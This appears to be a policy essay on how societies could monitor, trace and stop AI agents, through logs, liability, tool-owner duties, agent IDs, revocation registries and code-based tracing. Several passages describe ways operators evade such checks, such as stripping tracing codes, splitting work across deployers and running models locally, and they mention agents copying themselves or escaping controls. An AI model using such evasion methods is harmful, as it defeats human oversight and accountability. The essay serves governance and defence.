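A telephone company needs a physical network or a contract with someone who has one, and it gets its numbers from a controlled supply. The FCC knows who the providers are and can cut one off. A person can run an agent with a computer, an internet connection and a model, which may be an openly available one on her own machine. She doesn't have to register with any authority, so none can cut her off by removing her from a register.

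A user's internet provider is regulated, but it sees mostly encrypted traffic and can't tell a tool call from a web page. Agents can also work without MCP and A2A, whereas a caller has to use the telephone network to reach a telephone.

A phone call is also a simple event with a caller, a receiver and a time. A tool call might fetch the weather or empty a bank account, so rules for agents, unlike rules for phone calls, have to distinguish between actions.

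Several thousand telephone providers have registered with the FCC, more than the comparison suggests, and regulators have had particular trouble with small ones that carry traffic for anyone who pays. If regulators struggle with a few thousand registered companies, a duty on everyone who runs an agent looks unenforceable. The precedents are more useful for the companies in the agent economy that resemble carriers: banks, large cloud companies and the developers of the most capable models.

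### Where a law could attach a duty

**Government purchasing.** A government can refuse to buy agents that don't keep a usable log, often without a new law. Inspectors could run the test of ten known calls on each product before the government signs a contract. A vendor that sells one product to all its customers might then include the log for everyone rather than maintain two versions. To check whether this happens, the government could buy the ordinary commercial editions two years later, from vendors that won contracts and from similar vendors that didn't bid. If the winners' products log by default much more often than before and the non-bidders' products don't, the rule has probably spread beyond the government. The rule still wouldn't affect a hostile operator, who isn't trying to win a contract.

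**Liability.** Courts could presume that a firm was at fault if its agent caused harm and it can't show what the agent did. This would reverse the advice to log as little as possible. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, has a similar but weaker rule. The directive covers software, and a court can presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. But defendants must disclose only evidence at their disposal, so a company that never kept a log may have nothing to disclose. The directive also compensates people and not businesses, so it wouldn't cover firm C's dispute over the bolts.

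Liability does least to deter the very large harms that containment is most needed to prevent. A firm worth €20 million goes bankrupt whether its agent causes €30 million of harm or €100 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm. Compulsory insurance would help a little, though insurers cap what they pay. There would be evidence that liability works if firms facing the new presumption increased their logging more than similar firms that don't face it, and then had fewer or smaller losses. The drop in losses matters because more logging alone might only mean more paperwork.

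**Duties on large tool owners.** The law could require banks, cloud companies and suppliers of dangerous materials to refuse automated requests from anyone they can't identify, and to log the requests they accept. Only this duty would reach hostile operators directly, because they have to deal with such companies to do much harm. Many of these companies already answer to a regulator. The rule would have to cover all automated requests above some level of risk, since a bank can't reliably tell an agent from an ordinary program.

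A regulator could test this from outside by having a team send, say, 200 risky requests through agents with missing, stolen or invented identities, and counting how many the companies refuse. It should also track fraud at companies outside the rule. If refusals rise at the large banks and fraud rises by the same amount at small payment firms, the duty has moved the fraud without reducing it.

The law could require the few companies that run the most capable models to keep records of the actions those models request. This requirement would also cover shell commands and scripts, which a rule about MCP would miss. It would be the worst option for privacy, however, because the records would contain the work of millions of people.

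A regulator could check this by hiring testers to run planted schemes through each developer's models by several routes, and then asking the developer for the records. The useful figures are the share of planted actions for which the developer can produce records, how long it takes to produce them, and how many of the schemes it noticed before anyone asked. These figures would not show how many dangerous operators had switched to open models on their own machines. To learn that, investigators would have to look at the incidents that still happen and find out which models the agents were running on.

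## Who would operate the enforcement points

If the law required model developers to record every action their models request, a few companies would hold a detailed account of the tasks millions of people had delegated to agents, and would be able to block those tasks. Other legal duties would give similar power to banks, cloud companies or officials, so people who agree that agents need checks may still disagree about who should run them.

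### Six possible operators

Any of these organisations could run a check on firm B's sales agent:

| Operator | What it can see | What it can refuse | Whom it answers to | If it fails or abuses its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Its own agents' conversations and calls, on routes it controls | Any call on those routes | Owners, customers and courts | Its agents do harm unrecorded; it can spy on staff or delete evidence |
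| Cloud or gateway vendor | Its customers' traffic, sometimes with contents | Calls through its gateway, or use of its machines | Paying customers | One outage stops many firms' agents; it can study its customers' business |
| Identity provider | Sign-ins and grants of access, but no tool calls | New tokens | Paying customers | A thief with its signing key can pose as any agent it vouches for |
| Model developer | Prompts and requested actions on models it hosts | A single response or a whole account | Customers, investors and courts | One blind spot affects every firm that uses the model; it can misuse private conversations |
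| Tool owner | Requests to its own service | Any of those requests, by whatever route | Its customers, and a regulator if it is a bank | Harm passes through its service; it can shut out rivals' agents |
| Public authority | What others report, or what the law lets it demand | Little directly, but it can order others to refuse | Courts, the legislature and voters | It acts too late, or watches people without good reason |

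The employer knows the most about its own agents and has the strongest commercial reason to stop their mistakes. But in a dispute, the employer can be a suspect that also holds much of the evidence, as firm B is when firm C asks who reserved 400,000 bolts. A public authority has no stake in the dispute, but it learns of it only when somebody reports it.

Gateway vendors and identity providers serve many firms, so they could notice a pattern that spans several of them. But the firms they would have to report are their customers, and a vendor that reported one to a regulator might lose that customer and many others.

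The model developer sees requests for shell commands and scripts as well as MCP calls, and often the model's written reasoning. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cautions that such "internal monologues" may not reflect how the agent works. A developer can also miss what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI did for a week after the attack on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations are unproven, but the case could show how much monitoring a court expects of a model developer.

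For containment, the tool owner looks like the best single choice, since it can refuse a request however it arrives and doesn't work for the agent's operator. But it sees only its own service, so Firm C could stop a false reservation at its warehouse and never learn that the same agent had succeeded at another firm's.

### Where one firm's control ends

When firm B's agent calls firm C's server, both firms set rules for the call. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes the customer's authority over what its agent may do from the provider's authority over what its tool will accept. Firm B wants its orders to go through quickly, while firm C wants to avoid false ones, so they will probably set different limits.

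*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a design in which each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and keeps its own log. In its example, the receiving organisation checks the sender's certificate and confirms that its own agent is running the approved model, tools and prompt. It then applies a rule that outside requests may read its records but not change them. At firm C, this rule would have blocked the reservation of 400,000 bolts, but also every genuine reservation from another firm. Firm C would have to loosen the rule, and would then need to know what firm B's agent was allowed to order.

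Two careful firms can still have contradictory records. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* describes a customer whose system attests that it blocked an action, while the provider's system records that the action took effect. Each firm can use its own log to limit the damage, but neither log is enough to establish what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) therefore requires that a neutral third party be able to verify who asked whom without trusting either operator. Someone would have to fill that role, and neither firm's gateway vendor is an obvious candidate.

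Small firms may have no operator. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists what it considers a minimal set of controls for small and medium-sized companies, including a register of agents, a permission model, an audit trail, an incident process and a kill switch. A firm with six employees is unlikely to maintain all of these. The paper also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. A firm with this problem won't know that one of its agents is misbehaving, so it can't report it.

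A hostile owner runs his own gateway, so having more well-run firms elsewhere doesn't add a check to it. Those firms help only if they refuse his requests or tell others about him. At present, each firm may see only one harmless-looking request and have nobody to tell.

### What Chan and his co-authors propose

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI has written three papers, with different co-authors, on how outsiders could identify agents and respond to them. The papers focus mostly on "deployers", their term for companies that run agents or models for users, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

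*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Deployers could apply all three, since an agent's inputs and outputs already pass through their systems. For agents that people run themselves, the paper considers two other operators. Cloud companies could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they have these measures, and tool owners could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source. The cloud check would miss small deployments, and a malicious user could combine systems from several deployers so that none of them sees enough to be suspicious.

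*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session. The ID could link to documentation, past incidents and any agents the instance created. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation agent malfunctions and spams discussion forums. Each forum can already block the agent's access token, but the agent can move to another site. If several sites report the same ID, the deployer can find the session and shut it down.

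Another example is an agent that creates sub-agents to make scam calls, possibly through several deployers. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user, perhaps with a warrant for the deployers' logs. Chan and his co-authors concede that tracing internet addresses might also work, but more slowly. They also warn that people could lend their IDs and that attackers could put someone else's ID on their own agents, so an ID shouldn't be the only evidence against anyone.

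In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the legal identity of the user behind an agent's ID and reveal it only when the law required, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A service could also give agents a separate entrance, which it could close if a malicious message began to spread between agents, while keeping the entrance for people open. The paper notes that some tools for correcting an agent's actions help even if only one firm adopts them, whereas an ID is useless until other parties recognise it. Firm B therefore has a reason to start with approval steps and ways to undo an order, while getting everyone to recognise IDs is a harder task for society.

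Later work suggests that much of this remains unbuilt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent infrastructure as less mature for detecting and remedying harm. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no technical standard that covers a delegation from beginning to end.

### What screening across a society would need

The first requirement is shared record formats, so that someone outside firms A, B and C can match their entries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs specific enough to distinguish otherwise identical agents. It also recommends that the parties decide in advance who is accountable for what, since an investigation may never identify one decisive actor. In the bolts example, firms B and C could agree in their contract that firm B is accountable for any reservation that exceeds a customer's order.

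The firms would also need a duty to report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* explains that the company running one agent can't see what that agent's messages do to another, and that no intermediary can watch an agent on its owner's machine. Reports from the parties such an agent deals with may be the only source of information about it. Companies would hesitate to report their own failures, so the paper suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation. It also warns that agents could flood the system with convincing false reports. A duty limited to serious events, such as a large theft or an agent escaping its controls, would be easier to administer than one that covered every wrong order.

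#### Tracing an unknown agent

Investigators would then need lawful access to the records, and a way to find the right ones. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe a method that doesn't require agents to carry an ID. Suppose an unknown agent keeps making false reservations at firm C:

1. Firm C reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police.
2. That body has firm C include an unusual code in its next reply, for example RMA-7T4Q19.
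3. The agent passes the reply to its model, and the code enters the model company's logs.
4. The authorised body sends the code and a narrow time window to the model companies.
5. The company that finds the code can identify the session and account, warn or suspend the customer, and release a name under legal process.

A hostile operator could put a program in front of the model to rewrite incoming text and remove such codes. Chocron and colleagues counter this by using combinations of meaning that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. If the program removes those, the agent performs worse. They report that exact codes were detected almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade detection, and that the meaning-based method remained effective under the attacks they tested.

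The method could have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI as the source of its intruders. According to Chocron and colleagues, that connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met. But the method works only while the agent is still reading what the victim sends. It also requires the model company to keep logs and be honest, and it can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware.

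#### Stopping an agent everywhere

An agent with accounts at twelve services may hold twelve separate tokens. Firm B can disable its own agent, but if firm B is hostile or unreachable, each service has to block the agent separately. With a shared revocation list, all twelve could refuse the agent once somebody added its ID. If the services checked the list every five minutes and the agent made ten calls a second, it could make up to 3,000 calls before they all stopped it.

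A public registry could hold such a list. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes one for "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would do business. The registry would store each entity's owners and public keys, and the state or a body it designates would be the root of trust. Blycha and colleagues want a "legal kill switch" tied to an independent registry, but they list the registry's governance as an open question.

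It matters who can add an ID to the revocation list, because anyone who can do so can close a competitor's business for the day. One workable rule would let a firm revoke its own agents at once and let an outside body impose a hold of, say, 24 hours, which would lapse unless a court extended it. The hold would do little against an operator who can start a new agent under a new name, and even less against an agent that had copied itself elsewhere. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 article by Anthropic on the possibility that models could copy themselves without access to a data centre.

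#### Crossing borders

Firm A could be in Ohio, firm B in Germany and firm C in Singapore, with a model from a fourth country. A German court order doesn't by itself bind a Singaporean warehouse. Traditional requests for evidence between governments often take months, and by then short-lived logs are gone. The EU has a faster process. Under its electronic evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, authorities in one member state can order certain service providers in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A similar agreement for agents would have to include the countries that host the main model companies, and some governments won't trust one another with such orders.

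### Watching people through their agents

If a woman uses an agent to find a divorce lawyer, book a medical test and move her savings, a log of the agent's actions also records her private life. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) makes this point and adds that agents may be easier to monitor than people because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers. Governments could demand the records, or the deployers could misuse them.

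In response, the paper proposes collecting less data and restricting access to what is collected. An official studying how often agents make payments needs only totals. An investigator with a suspect could request particular records by showing a compelling need and getting approval from an independent adjudicator. Real-time monitoring can also block a clear violation without storing the conversation, but investigators still want logs because monitoring can't find harm that nobody knew to look for.

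Requiring a warrant for access is a good rule, but a later government could change it while the old records still exist. A short retention period gives stronger protection because no one can seize a deleted conversation, and it may still allow tracing. As of 2024, Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept logs for 72 hours, according to Chan and colleagues. That would be long enough to search for a planted code if the authorities acted promptly, but much too short for a fraud that the victim discovers the next quarter. A sensible compromise would be to keep payment and other high-risk records for months and ordinary conversations for days.

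### A store that attracts attackers

A central database of agents' actions would be an attractive target for spies, so it would be best not to build one. Each firm can instead keep its own records and deposit only their hashes with an outside party, who could later tell if a record had changed but couldn't read it.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) shows how a verifier could then work. For each message, the firms preserve a bundle of evidence, which may include proof that the message was in a signed log, a witness's confirmation of the log's state and a record of who delegated the task. The verifier can check the bundle later without contacting the systems that produced it. Each kind of evidence supports only a limited claim. For example, proof that an entry was in the log doesn't show that anyone authorised the action.

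Local storage reduces the damage from one break-in, but local stores can still be breached. The hackers who copied US wiretap information in 2024 got it from individual telephone companies. Many small stores would also be poorly protected, and firm B's six employees will probably guard a log less well than a large cloud company would. Small firms might do better to store encrypted records with a specialist and keep the key themselves, with a sealed copy of the key that a court could order opened.

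### Market power and shut-out developers

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell agents, cloud services and security tools. If they also ran the certified gateways that customers had to send agent traffic through, they could favour their own agents or learn which rival products were succeeding. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a less overt version of the problem, in which a dominant company's ID system doesn't recognise its competitors' IDs. It compares this to a restaurant that can't move its profile from Yelp to Google.

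Open formats and a legal duty to accept other companies' IDs would help. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) argues that the broader ecosystem needs registries run by a community rather than a single vendor, as with the internet's domain names and email. Regulators could also bar gateway vendors from using customers' traffic to design competing products. These rules are easier to set before everyone depends on one system. For example, the internet's routing protocol lets any network claim to have a route to any other, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site down worldwide. Chan and colleagues note that networks have still been slow to adopt a version in which such claims can be verified.

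If banks, shops and email services accepted only agents from approved companies, a developer who runs an open model on her own computer would have to use one of those companies or do without the services. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests a free, automatic issuer of IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, the nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates. Chan and colleagues also argue in the IDs paper that services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with tighter limits on large transactions.

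A hostile owner could get a free automatic ID too, which weakens this reply. The ID would let a service recognize a returning caller and block him after the first offence, but it would not show that he is honest. The requirement to prove a legal identity should therefore apply to a short list of dangerous actions, such as large transfers or orders for pathogens, so that a hobbyist's agent could still read web pages without anyone's permission.

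### What the foundations control

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted both protocols since A2A joined it in August 2026, but it hosts only the text of the standards and the projects that maintain it, which does not make it a natural operator of enforcement points. The projects make most of the technical decisions about the standards. Model Context Protocol explains that MCP's working groups sort proposals in their own areas, and that each priority on the roadmap has Core Maintainers responsible for it. These people could require an audit record in any software that claims to follow MCP.

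The foundations behind MCP and A2A couldn't see whether a firm kept a log. A tool call goes from one firm's client to another firm's server, through whatever gateways those firms choose, and neither protocol sends the foundations a copy. The foundations can't shut down an agent, and the open licences let a hostile operator use the standards without asking. The MCP project runs a public registry of servers. Removing a malicious server from it would make the server harder to find, but clients that already had its address could still connect.

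The foundations would probably contribute more by publishing a precise record format and a public test for it, which a bank or a regulator could require. They could in principle build a monitoring service instead and ask firms to use it, but they would be inspecting the companies that fund them and would have no legal power to demand a record.

### Authorities that vouch for records

Suppose firm B produces signed records with cMCP, the attested gateway. Firm C may not know how to check the hardware's signature or whether the software version is safe. Siddique proposes a commercial authority that would check both for firm C. Anyone could produce evidence in an open format, and companies would compete to vouch for it.

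He draws a comparison with certificate authorities on the web. A website's owner can create a cryptographic key for free, and a certificate authority issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to, say, firm-b.example. Browsers check the certificate before they show the site as secure. The system works at very large scale, and firm C's buyers rely on it daily without knowing which authority vouched for which site.

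The comparison makes the proposal look better than it is in one respect. A certificate authority checks a fairly simple fact, whether the applicant controls a web address, and even a site that steals passwords can get a certificate. An authority for agent records could confirm that approved software signed a record, but it couldn't confirm from the record alone that firm B had sent all its calls through that software. A customer who sees the authority's seal may well assume that firm B had.

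Web certificates also have enforcers, the browser makers. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks. No program like a browser checks agent records for every firm. Large banks and insurers could do some of the enforcement by publishing which authorities they accept, but that would give them much of the power that the open format was supposed to spread.

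Another problem is that firm B would pay the authority that judges its records. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often did none of the checks it claimed. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites needed a seal more. Siddique acknowledges that commercial authorities could bring back the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid, and that the largest one might change the format to suit its own needs. He leaves open whether such authorities should exist.

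If these authorities do appear, a regulator could test them with planted records. It might send each authority 100 records, including 20 from cMCP's software-only mode, from hardware with a known fault or from a gateway with the wrong policy, and publish how many of those 20 each authority approved. A separate batch should come from a gateway that handled only half of an agent's calls. An authority could detect the missing calls only by comparing firm B's records with the tool owners' logs, which firm C and its competitors would have to agree to share.
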